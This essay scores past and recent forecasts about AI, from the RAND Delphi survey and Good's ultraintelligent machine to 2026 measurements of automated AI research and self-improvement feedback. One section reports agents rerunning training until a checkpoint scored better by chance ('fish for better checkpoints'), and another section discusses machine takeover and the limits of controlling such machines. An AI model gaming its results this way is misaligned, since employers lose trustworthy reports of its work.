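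Minsky's forecasts varied more than his reputation suggests. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence within his lifetime. He died in 2016, before they had. In a passage quoted in *The Mind of the Machine*, an essay on intelligent computers, he thought it unreasonable to expect machines to become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop, but found it "hard to say how close we are". In 1967 he wrote more definitely that within a generation few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years and the AI of 2026 is good enough to count, this took 2.0 to 2.4 times as long as he predicted.

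### The RAND survey of 1964

All of these were guesses by individuals or small groups. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, tried to improve on them by asking many experts. Their study for RAND, a research institute in California, used the Delphi technique, in which experts fill in a questionnaire without meeting, so a forceful speaker cannot sway the others. Each expert then sees a summary of everyone's answers and the reasons of those who disagree, and may answer again.

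Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 replied, just over half of them RAND staff or consultants. The respondents formed six panels, on subjects from population to space travel, and each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart. For each proposed development, an expert gave the probability that it would happen in each of several periods. Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each expert's probabilities added up to 50 per cent, and took the median of those years as the panel's forecast.

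The science panel's median forecast for drugs that produce specific changes in personality was 2050 when it first considered the question, 2000 in the next round, and 1983 in the last, a shift of 67 years within months. Gordon and Helmer had reworded the question and some panel members had changed, which may explain much of the shift. The experts' growing agreement at the end was not evidence that they were right.

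The automation panel's closest item to Good's subject was a machine that could understand a standard IQ test, printed in English and perhaps with diagrams, and score above 150. The panel ranked it 18th of 25 items by median date, two places after the widespread use of robots to collect refuse, do housework and inspect sewers. This order was wrong, since by 2025 the best chatbots scored well above the human average on such tests, while few homes had a robot that could do more than clean the floor or cut the grass.

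The score for machine translation depends heavily on what the science panel meant by "automated language translators". The panel expected them before reliable weather forecasts, for which its median was 1975. By 1970 the US Air Force was using SYSTRAN, a crude Russian translation program, so the panel was right on the loosest reading. If it meant translation good enough for general use, the neural systems of 2016 are a fairer test. They took 53 years instead of at most 12, so the ratio of actual to predicted time is at least 4.4.

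*How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), a RAND article, counts translation among the successes, along with artificial organs and oral contraceptives. But this shows only that these things exist, not that they arrived when the panels expected. The experts also sometimes underestimated the pace of change. Bauman gives their population forecast as 8 billion people by 2100, which the world reached in 2022, for an error ratio of 0.4.

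### The sceptics

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and one of the first full-time researchers on machine translation, argued in 1960 that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," said of a child's lost toy box that has just been found. A reader knows that "pen" means a playpen here because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel held that no imaginable program could work this out because it would need an encyclopedia's worth of facts about the world, and he dismissed the idea of giving a computer such knowledge.

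Bar-Hillel was right about the knowledge the problem required, but wrong that no computer could have it. Language models learned enough of the relevant facts from text, and chatbots now interpret the sentence correctly. Under the scoring rule, a forecast of "never" allows an unlimited number of years, so its ratio is zero once the event happens, the worst possible score for a pessimistic forecast. That seems harsh, since his advice was sound for half a century. If he had said "not for fifty years", his ratio would have been about 1.2, better than that of any optimist in this section.

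Mortimer Taube, a librarian, argued in a 1961 book that translation needs intuition, which computers cannot have. He relied partly on Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. Muehlhauser objects that Taube never explained why the theorem should limit machines but not brains. Taube's score is also zero, and his reasons were worse than Bar-Hillel's.

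The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's predictions are harder to score. "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", his 1965 report for RAND, argued that success on simple problems did not show that the same methods would work on hard ones. People notice what matters in a situation without checking it against a list of rules, and Dreyfus saw no sign that rule-based programs could do the same. Muehlhauser, who had expected a poor critique, found it largely correct and for roughly the right reasons. But Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed by the methods of the day. He has been right so far about those methods, because the systems that succeeded learned from examples. Those systems run on digital computers, so if his claim is taken to cover all digital computers, he was as wrong as Bar-Hillel. He named no date, so a ratio can't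 be calculated for the narrower claim about methods.

Shannon was perhaps the best forecaster of the group. In 1963 he expected programs that search by rules of thumb to produce remarkable advances within ten or twenty years. He did not expect spectacular results from simulated nerve cells in that time without a breakthrough in brain research. Both forecasts were accurate, and the second contradicts Good's guess that partly random networks would have striking successes by 1978. Shannon also thought that machines cleverer than people were a long way off, if they ever came, which was a vaguer and therefore safer forecast than Good's.

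John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Laboratories, was another doubter. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person, and eventually handwriting too. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long. He lived until 2002, by which time neural networks on later computers were reading handwritten cheques. Pierce also chaired the committee that reported unfavourably on machine translation in 1966.

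### Was early AI as over-optimistic as its reputation?

The most extravagant forecast from the period may not be genuine. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. Even if ChatGPT was such a machine, it took 6.5 to 17 times as long to arrive as the quote predicted. Minsky denied making the forecast and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser gives other reasons to distrust the article. Brad Darrach, who wrote it, called Turing "Ronald" and misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about. He also claimed that the robot could explore the Moon for months without instructions, when it could barely travel down a straight corridor.

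In a 2016 review, Muehlhauser concluded that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers often exaggerate it. Most early researchers published no date for human-level AI, and only five of the 65 published forecasts in one collection came from the first AI scientists. Cautious researchers may have had less reason to write on the subject. After about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and the boom of the early 1980s was mainly about commercial programs for narrow tasks.

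The earliest survey of experts also suggests moderate views. In 1972 Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Firschein (1973) republished the answers in a Delphi study of when AI products would reach the market. According to Muehlhauser, 27 per cent expected it within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent in more than 50 years. If the middle group's answers were spread evenly, the median forecast was about 42 years, or 2014.

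| Forecaster | Forecast | Years allowed | Years taken | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Success in a five-minute imitation game | 50 | 75 | 1.5 |
| Good, 1958 | A really useful artificial brain | 20 | 64 | 3.2 |
| Air Force group, cited in 1960 | Machines do much militarily important thinking alone | 20 | about 62 | 3.1 |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 20 | more than 66 | at least 3.3 |
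| Bar-Hillel, 1960 | Fully automatic, high-quality translation is impossible | no limit | about 60 | 0 |
| RAND science panel, 1963 | Automated translators | at most 12 | 53, if they must be good | at least 4.4 |
| Minsky, 1967 | AI is substantially solved | 25 to 30 | 59, if 2026 counts | 2.0 to 2.4 |
| Experts surveyed in 1972 | Intelligence at adult human level | about 42 | at least 54 | at least 1.3 |

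So the reputation is partly deserved. Forecasts made around 1960 that named a date were usually too early by a factor of three or more, and several came from leaders of the field. John McCarthy reportedly founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade, and said in 2006 that AI had proved "harder than we thought". But people outside this small group did not have to believe these forecasts. Muehlhauser thought that in the 1960s he might have been persuaded after a few hours with the optimists, but that after more than 40 hours of study his views would probably have been closer to those of Shannon and Pierce.

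How accurate Good's forecast looks also depends on the year in which one judges it. By 2016 the wait for his useful brain had already lasted 2.9 times as long as he had guessed, and nobody knew how much higher the ratio would go. It settled at 3.2 with the arrival of ChatGPT in 2022. That is a large error, but proportionally smaller than the error of anyone who in 1958 had expected the wait to last 250 years.

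### Forecasts since 2024

Recent forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake. In October 2026, Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting political events, underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and Todd found that what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18. That is one to three times as long as promised, so at worst their forecasts were proportionally about as far off as Good's.

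The largest error concerned mathematics. In December 2024 more than a thousand AI researchers answered a survey that asked when AI would solve an important open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. AI solved such a problem in September 2026, less than two years after the survey rather than nearly thirty. The forecast was too long by a factor of about 17, an error several times as large as Good's or Simon's.

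Todd's own forecasts were also too slow. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers a computer can check, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025, in less than 0.3 of the time he had forecast, and 94 per cent by September 2026. He says he was wrong to doubt that the faster progress since 2024 would continue, and that he misread the scores. Near the bottom of the scale, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20 per cent, because each is a doubling.

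Some recent forecasts were close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares survey forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7. For a test of simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60 per cent and the actual score was 72.6. However, the forecasters were predicting only a year ahead, on tests that already had published scores.

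## What would follow once machines could design machines

The last page of Good's IBM lecture is about what would happen once machines had taken over science and technology. Good thought nobody would need to work any more. This might lead to utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing, he wrote, would be to give them the aim of serving human beings.

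In his 1962 essay, Good wrote that medicine would advance by "giant strides every month" and that machines might push human scientists into the background. But the end of disease would bring overpopulation, and cheap robots, with their brains in the main machines, would bring unemployment. Good thought the machines would therefore need to make useful political and economic suggestions to compensate for the problems their existence caused.

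No machine can yet design its successor without people, so most of these forecasts are still unresolved. We can already check whether small artificial brains are useless, as Good thought, and how much research and other work machines have taken over.

### Critical size and the transition period

Good expected an artificial brain to be of little use below a "critical size", a term from nuclear physics. In a small lump of uranium, most neutrons escape before they can split another nucleus, so a chain reaction dies out, but in a slightly larger lump it keeps growing. Turing had asked in 1950 whether minds behave similarly. He suggested that most people respond to a new idea with less than one further idea on average, while a few produce a whole theory.

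Good did not define the critical size or put a number on it. He came closest to arguing for it in a note to the 1962 essay, where he repeated R. A. Fairthorne's warning that experiments on artificial neural networks might be very misleading if the networks had too few components, much as a small model of a machine can behave differently from the full-sized one.

If Good was right, builders would have little to show for their work until they were close to success. The "transition period" between having no very good machine and having large numbers of superb ones would then be very short. This is why he valued AI research on ordinary computers, even though he expected the best machines to rely on neural networks. Even a small program that plays draughts or proves theorems can be useful on its own, so people would meet partly intelligent machines sooner and have more time to adapt.

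Such programs would start the transition earlier without delaying its end, so it would last longer. Good did not consider that they might also make the transition end sooner by attracting money and helping researchers learn what worked.

### Useful at a billionth of the size

Neural networks turned out to be useful at a tiny fraction of the brain's size. A network of the kind that read bank cheques in the 1990s had about 60,000 adjustable connection strengths, less than a billionth of the number of synapses in the cortex. Machines were then useful for decades before any could hold a conversation, so Good's critical size was wrong as a forecast of how large a network had to be to be useful.

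Recent progress has been fast but fairly steady. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task a system can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) lists the results for leading models: about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by the spring of 2026. Task length grew eight- to tenfold in each full year.

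Steady growth can still lead to a short transition. If task length grew ninefold a year, it would go from 12 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in a little over two years. Good was also right that many capable machines would follow soon after the first. A developer can run thousands of copies of a model after training it. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform.

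Good's remedy worked, but not as he expected. He contrasted artificial brains with programs on ordinary computers, but engineers ended up running the artificial brains as programs on ordinary computers. Both kinds of research used the same hardware, and people saw each stage of progress as it happened.

### Where a threshold could still lie

Some abilities do seem to appear suddenly as networks grow. OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 correctly added pairs of three-digit numbers about 80 per cent of the time, while a version a thirteenth of the size managed less than 10 per cent. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued in 2023 that many such jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a network gets each digit of an answer right with probability p. Its chance of getting all k digits right is

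p^k

If each digit is independently right with probability p, the chance of getting a ten-digit answer entirely right is 0.1 per cent when p is 0.5, 11 per cent when p is 0.8 and 60 per cent when p is 0.95. The underlying skill improves steadily, but scores on a test that counts only perfect answers stay near zero and then jump. This weakens the case for a hidden critical size but does not remove it, because many real jobs also require perfect answers. For example, a program with one wrong line may not run.

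A better case for a threshold concerns self-improvement rather than usefulness. Suppose that each unit of progress in AI speeds up research enough to produce r further units. One unit from outside, such as a new chip or a human idea, then leads to a total of

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

provided that r is below 1. If r is 0.5, the total is 2 units, and if r is 0.9, it is 10. At r = 1 the sum has no limit and progress no longer needs a push from outside, which is what happens in uranium at the critical size. Machines can be very useful, and improve smoothly, long before r reaches 1. The decades of useful machines therefore say nothing against a threshold of this kind. Whether one lies close ahead depends on how much AI already contributes to AI research.

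### Choosing experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn (*TasteVal*, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments and interpret the results. They wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research and kept them secret so that no model could have seen solutions. In a similar problem that they published as an example, the researcher picks 500 million tokens from about five billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages, aiming to make a small model trained on the selection as good as possible.

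The model under test only describes each experiment. A second model, the same in every run, writes the code, runs it on a single Nvidia chip and reports the results, which keeps programming skill out of the comparison. The run ends after 40 hours of computing or 120 hours in all. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same limits, at least two on each problem, and took the best human attempt as the standard. The score is

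compute multiplier = computing the expert needed ÷ computing the model needed

to reach the same result. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent range of 1.15 to 4.37. A run with it cost about $280 on average, against about $9,100 for an expert. The multiplier of the leading models had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

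The final results show no acceleration. Measured against the expert's, the models' final scores doubled every 14.6 months throughout the period. Both trends can be real because gains usually become harder to find as a run goes on, so a model may match the expert in half the time and then improve little in the remaining hours. But the three-month figure is based on models from less than a year, and forecasting an explosion from it means assuming that saving computing matters more than reaching a better result.

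Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' submissions and about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs, and found no component that was absent from the published literature. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so the problems may not call for new ideas. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four problems, as usually happens in real research, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by half or slightly more.

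The test also leaves out the choice of what to work on, which is hard to measure because experts disagree about it. Anthropic built a benchmark from safety researchers' preferences between 92 pairs of research proposals and estimated that other human researchers would agree with those preferences only 77 per cent of the time.

### Inventing a method

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which Epoch AI asked two AI agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new way of improving a trained model. Each agent had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with those of a recent paper by human researchers, which neither agent had seen. The paper was on a technique by which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

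Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15 per cent after Epoch AI accounted for how much Sol's method slowed training. Sol had apparently adapted existing methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Two newer models had probably been trained on the human paper but still did not match its result, so the idea was hard to carry out as well as to think of.

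This is good evidence that a developer could not yet leave AI research to these agents. It is weaker evidence that they are worse than ordinary researchers, because Epoch AI compared them with one successful paper, and most projects people start do not produce a method that good.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test with a less selective standard. Agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors then reviewed the results. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on AI models. The agents read the literature and ran hundreds of experiments without help, but the reviewers gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents kept following unpromising lines of work, though review tools had pointed out many of the faults. Neither agent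 spent half its budget. The reviewers knew the questions better than anybody and had rival answers, which may have made them strict.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, distinguish shallow improvements from deep ones, which helps reconcile these results. AI has made some large shallow gains. One system made a calculation used in AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, more than 15 per cent faster than the best human version. The experts who had set the problem thought its strategy resembled that of the best people, "but executed better". People made a deep improvement in October 2024, when a new training method called Muon cut the time to train a small language model by 21 per cent, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. The two gains are similar in size, but a new method can lead to further improvements, while careful tuning of an old one eventually stops producing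 gains.

### Inside the laboratories

AI now writes most of the leading developers' code, but coding is only part of their research. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March, and collaborated with people on more than 90 per cent. It was not fully autonomous in any of it. If the 26 per cent were a share of the time, and AI could do that part instantly, the work as a whole would still take 74 per cent as long, so it would go only 1.35 times as fast. This is the bottleneck that Thorstad described, and it limits speed much less as the share rises. At 90 per cent, the work would go ten times as fast.

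OpenAI's figures are similar. In September, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents did 3.1 working days of effort for every eight hours of human labour, though they seldom did high-level planning. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October. Their success rate was 79 per cent at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models.

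None of these figures measures how much faster the research goes, because agents can waste days of effort. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small trial that measured speed directly. Participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, each using one of two randomly assigned models. Those using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which is 1.8 times as fast. This is a large gain from one model to the next, but the trial tested only a single well-defined task.

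Outsiders have trouble answering the larger question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on unusual access to the company, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

### Can the loop sustain itself?

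Estimates of the feedback's strength differ widely. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam argues that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In the simple sum above, that puts r between 0.1 and 0.2, so AI would add only 11 to 25 per cent to progress from other sources. Naam notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that the same may happen here.

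Jaffe and Sherburn describe a model, by a group of economists led by Tom Cunningham, that puts the loop much closer to the threshold. The model uses Epoch AI's index of general capability. For progress in AI software to sustain itself, each extra point on the index must raise the effective amount of research by about 17 per cent. Based on the speed-ups that developers report, the economists estimate an increase of about 9 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, the loop would need to be 1.7 times as strong to reach the threshold.

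That estimate leaves out improvements in the choice of experiments, so Jaffe and Sherburn added their own measurements. With these included, progress in a fully automated laboratory would sustain itself over most of the range that the economists consider plausible for the benefit of better researchers. If a third of the money still went to human researchers, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all if experiments also took more than about 30 per cent of spending. The result therefore depends heavily on full automation, which no laboratory has reached.

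They also put their figure into the AI Futures Model, a simulation by a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo. In this model, a "taste-only singularity" means that each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, purely because AI chooses better experiments. This corresponds to an exponent above 1 in the growth equation from Good's argument.

| Result of 10,000 simulations | With Kokotajlo's figure for taste | With Jaffe and Sherburn's figure |
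|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51 per cent | 88 per cent |
| Median date of artificial superintelligence | mid-2030 | late 2028 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46 per cent | 69 per cent |

Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations. The results depend on the assumptions that the trend since December 2025 continues, that it also holds in laboratories with thousands of chips, and that judgment about which problems to tackle improves as fast as judgment about experiments. The table is most useful for showing how sensitive the date is to a single parameter, which researchers had previously set by expert opinion. Changing that parameter moves the date by more than a year and a half.

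### An important new theorem

Machines have come closest to taking over in mathematics. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős expected the maximum to grow only slightly faster than n, like n raised to a power that approaches 1. The disproof shows that, for some fixed power above 1, there are arbitrarily large arrangements in which the number of such pairs is at least n raised to that power. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

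The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Millennium Prize problem is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's solution of September 2026 proves that it can, with speeds becoming infinite, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. This counts as an answer under the official statement of the problem. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, equivalent to a century of continuous work for one agent. In *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, produced with a great deal of help from AI, that a flow can break down without any outside force.

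Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in the theory of computation that dates from the late 1970s. It concerns two similar formulas, the determinant and the permanent. For a 2 by 2 table of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with n rows and n columns, both formulas add up n! products, but the determinant gives some of them minus signs. Those minus signs allow a shortcut that computes the determinant in about n³ steps. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it requires eventually outgrows every fixed power of n. Lance Fortnow, who works on such problems, considered this the field's most important result of the year so far.

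These results settle the forecast by Simon and Newell that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem by November 1967. The machine both discovered that Erdős was wrong and proved it, so the result of May 2026 meets even a strict reading of the forecast. It took 68 and a half years instead of ten, an error ratio of 6.9. An earlier candidate is the proof of the Robbins conjecture, a statement about the laws of logic that people had failed to prove since the 1930s. A program by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory proved it in October 1996 after running for eight days. That gives a ratio of 3.9, the same as for the chess championship, but few mathematicians outside the subject had needed the answer.

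Good's forecast about science partly came true in mathematics in 2026. Machines solved problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve, though people still chose most of the problems. The same year's agents could not reinvent a training method, a task where results are harder to check. A computer can check a proof line by line and reject every wrong one, so thousands of agents can try thousands of approaches with little risk of accepting an error. An AI experiment gives a noisy result, and an agent can mislead itself or its employer by repeating the experiment until it gets a good result by chance. Most of science has the same problem, and medicine also needs trials that take years.

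### The need to work

People still need to work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. At that rate, it would double in 33 years.

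Employment shows a clearer change, though its cause is uncertain. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, 2026) reports a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while other employment has grown by 4.4 million. The study attributes the gap to firms not hiring rather than to layoffs, and suggests AI as one possible cause. Good expected the opposite order, with low-grade robots causing the unemployment.

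### From survival to extinction

Good opened the 1965 monograph by claiming that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". He called the machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is circular, because only a machine already under some control can be trusted to advise honestly on how to control it. His 1958 proposal, to give machines the aim of serving people, has the same problem, since he did not explain how to do this or how to check that it had worked.

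Good later changed his mind. Barrat writes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that he learned of this from Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for some thirty years. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good an award and asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony, and Pendleton later gave Barrat a copy. In it Good quoted his opening sentence about survival, said he had written it during the Cold War, and added that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent machines from taking over, and compared people to lemmings.

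Barrat suggests that Good's early hope came from the war, when machines at Bletchley Park helped defeat a mortal threat. This is plausible but hard to confirm. Barrat also dates the idea of an intelligence explosion to the early 1960s, after Good had studied the perceptron. That is too late, because the 1958 IBM lecture already contains the argument and the 1951 review contains a hint of it.

The change is clearest in Good's views on rivalry between countries. In 1962 he wanted a single machine under United Nations control. If America and Russia each built one first, he expected the two machines to meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to join together. He called this a possible route to world government. By 1998 he thought competition between countries would prevent anyone from stopping. In the passage Barrat quotes, he gave no date and, unusually for him, no odds.

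## Why some forecasts did better than others

Good and his contemporaries made forecasts on subjects ranging from the speed of a switch to the end of work. In the table, an error ratio of 2 means an event took twice as long as predicted.

| Forecast | Made | Date named | Outcome | Error ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing: computers that store a billion binary digits | 1950 | about 2000 | by 1985 | at most 0.7 | Too cautious |
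| Good: electronic units "perhaps a million times as fast" as neurons | Dec 1958 | Dec 1968 | 1968 | 1.0 | Right |
| Good: very small units "will be inexpensive" | Dec 1958 | Dec 1968 | 1968 to 1971 | 1.0 to 1.3 | Right or nearly |
| Moore: 65,000 components on a chip | Apr 1965 | 1975 | about 1977 | 1.2 | Nearly right |
| Good: large computers will "surely" reach a billion pulses a second | Apr 1963 | 1980 | 2001 | 2.2 | Too early |
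| Good: an artificial brain for about $500 million | 1962 | 1978 | similar real cost in 2025 | none for a price | Right by luck |
| Good: "some very striking successes" for partly random networks | Jan 1958 | Jan 1978 | 2012 | 2.7 | Too early |
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine will probably be "ultraparallel" | Apr 1963 | none | leading AI systems run on parallel chips | none | Right so far |
| Simon and Newell: a computer will be world chess champion | Nov 1957 | Nov 1967 | 1997 | 3.9 | Too early |
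| Good: a really good chess machine is "an open question" | Jan 1958 | Jan 1978 | 1983 to 1988 | 1.3 to 1.5 | Fair |
| Bellman: draughts will be "completely decidable" | 1965 | 1975 | 2007 | 4.2 | Too early |
| Good: Go will be harder to program than chess | Jan 1965 | none | computers won at Go 19 years later than at chess | none | Right |
| Turing: success in a five-minute imitation game | 1950 | about 2000 | 2025 | 1.5 | Too early |
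| Good: "a really useful artificial brain" | Dec 1958 | Dec 1978 | 2022 | 3.2 | Too early |
| Simon: machines can do "any work that a man can do" | 1960 | 1980 | not yet | at least 3.3 | Too early |
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | Apr 1963 | end of 2000 | not yet | at least 1.7 | Too early |
| Minsky: AI "substantially solved" | 1967 | 1992 to 1997 | 2026, if at all | 2.0 to 2.4 | Too early |
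| Good: explosive development of science | 1962 | 1978 | 2026 at the earliest | at least 4.0 | Too early |
| Simon and Newell: a computer will prove an important new theorem | Nov 1957 | Nov 1967 | 2026 | 6.9 | Too early |
| Good: small artificial brains will be of little use | 1958 | none | small networks read cheques in the 1990s | none | Wrong |
| Good: nobody will need to work | Dec 1958 | none | people still work | none | Unresolved |

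### Parts, machines and minds

Sixteen of these forecasts have an error ratio, with a median of 2.2. The four about parts and memory all have ratios between 0.7 and 1.3, while the median for the other twelve is about 3. Good's forecast for the speed of whole computers was less accurate than his forecast for their parts, but more accurate than most forecasts about games or minds.

For arrival dates, the ratio of actual to predicted waiting time runs from 1.5 for Turing's short conversation to at least 3.3 for Simon's machine that can do any job. The minimum for Good's ultraintelligent machine is lower than Simon's, at 1.7, only because Good allowed 38 years and the wait is not over. If such a machine arrived in 2040, the ratio would be 2.0. The forecasts about consequences that can already be scored did worst.

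I. J. Good was better at predicting what would work than when it would work. He expected machines to learn from reward and to have millions of units working at once, and he ranked Go as harder than chess. But these forecasts had no dates, so they could not be wrong about timing, and he would have had an even chance of ranking the two games correctly by guessing. His estimate of the price of an artificial brain was close only by luck.

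### Trends that somebody had measured

Moore, who had data from his own industry, was nearly right. Simon and Newell had no ratings of chess programs to extend, and their chess forecast took 3.9 times as long to come true as they predicted. A forecast made by extending the ratings from 1967 through 1978 would have taken 1.4 times as long as predicted.

Good could also have extrapolated from past clock rates. The Pilot ACE ran at a million pulses a second in 1950 and the CDC 6600 at ten million in 1964. At that pace, a tenfold rise every 14 years, large computers would have reached a billion in 1992. They reached it in 2001, which gives this forecast from 1964 a ratio of 1.3, against Good's 2.2. But somebody who started from the IBM 7090 of 1959, which took fewer than half a million steps a second, would have seen a more than twentyfold rise in five years and forecast a billion by about 1972,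 for a ratio of almost 5. Two points are a weak basis for a trend, and it is easy to choose the pair that fits once the outcome is known.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested trends without this benefit of hindsight. They gathered yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each technology, they made forecasts from past years by assuming that the average of the previous five yearly changes would continue. They then compared these 6,391 forecasts, made up to 20 years ahead, with the actual costs.

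In the simplest version of their model, the typical error in the logarithm of the cost is

K × √(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the usual size of a year's surprise, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes that the forecaster uses. The τ under the root comes from surprises that pile up over time. The τ²/m comes from misjudging the trend itself, which matters more and more at long range and less with a longer record. The real errors were larger than this formula gives, because good years tended to follow good years and bad years bad ones.

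For transistors, the cost fell by about 40 per cent a year and K was 0.24. A 20-year forecast based on five yearly changes would typically miss the cost by a factor of more than 20, allowing for runs of good and bad years. But transistors became cheaper so quickly that a factor of 20 is only about six years of progress. Measured in time, the error ratio would typically lie between 0.7 and 1.3, the same range as for the four forecasts about parts and memory.

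Farmer and Lafond's results make trend forecasts look a little too accurate. They dropped 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive, and a forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. They also found signs that progress was slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years. Extending a cost trend also requires a record of past costs, which exists only for things that people already make. In 1958 there was no such record for artificial brains, so Good had no trend to extend.

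### Clear targets and single advances

A precise target did not make a forecast more accurate. The forecasts about becoming world chess champion, solving draughts and reaching a billion pulses a second all had clear targets, yet their ratios are 3.9, 4.2 and 2.2. Precision only makes it possible to give a forecast a single ratio. The ratio for Good's "really useful" brain ranges from 1.1 to 3.4, depending on what counts as useful.

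The number of advances each forecast required explains more of the difference. A fast gate needed one good circuit, but a fast computer also needed short wires, cooling and clean signals. If a project depends on five independent advances, and each has an even chance of arriving by the deadline, the chance that all five do is one in 32. Forecasters who judge each step likely can easily overlook how unlikely the whole project is. Draughts does not fit this explanation well, since Schaeffer's group needed little except a clever search, a huge table and faster computers, yet solving the game took four times as long as Bellman thought.

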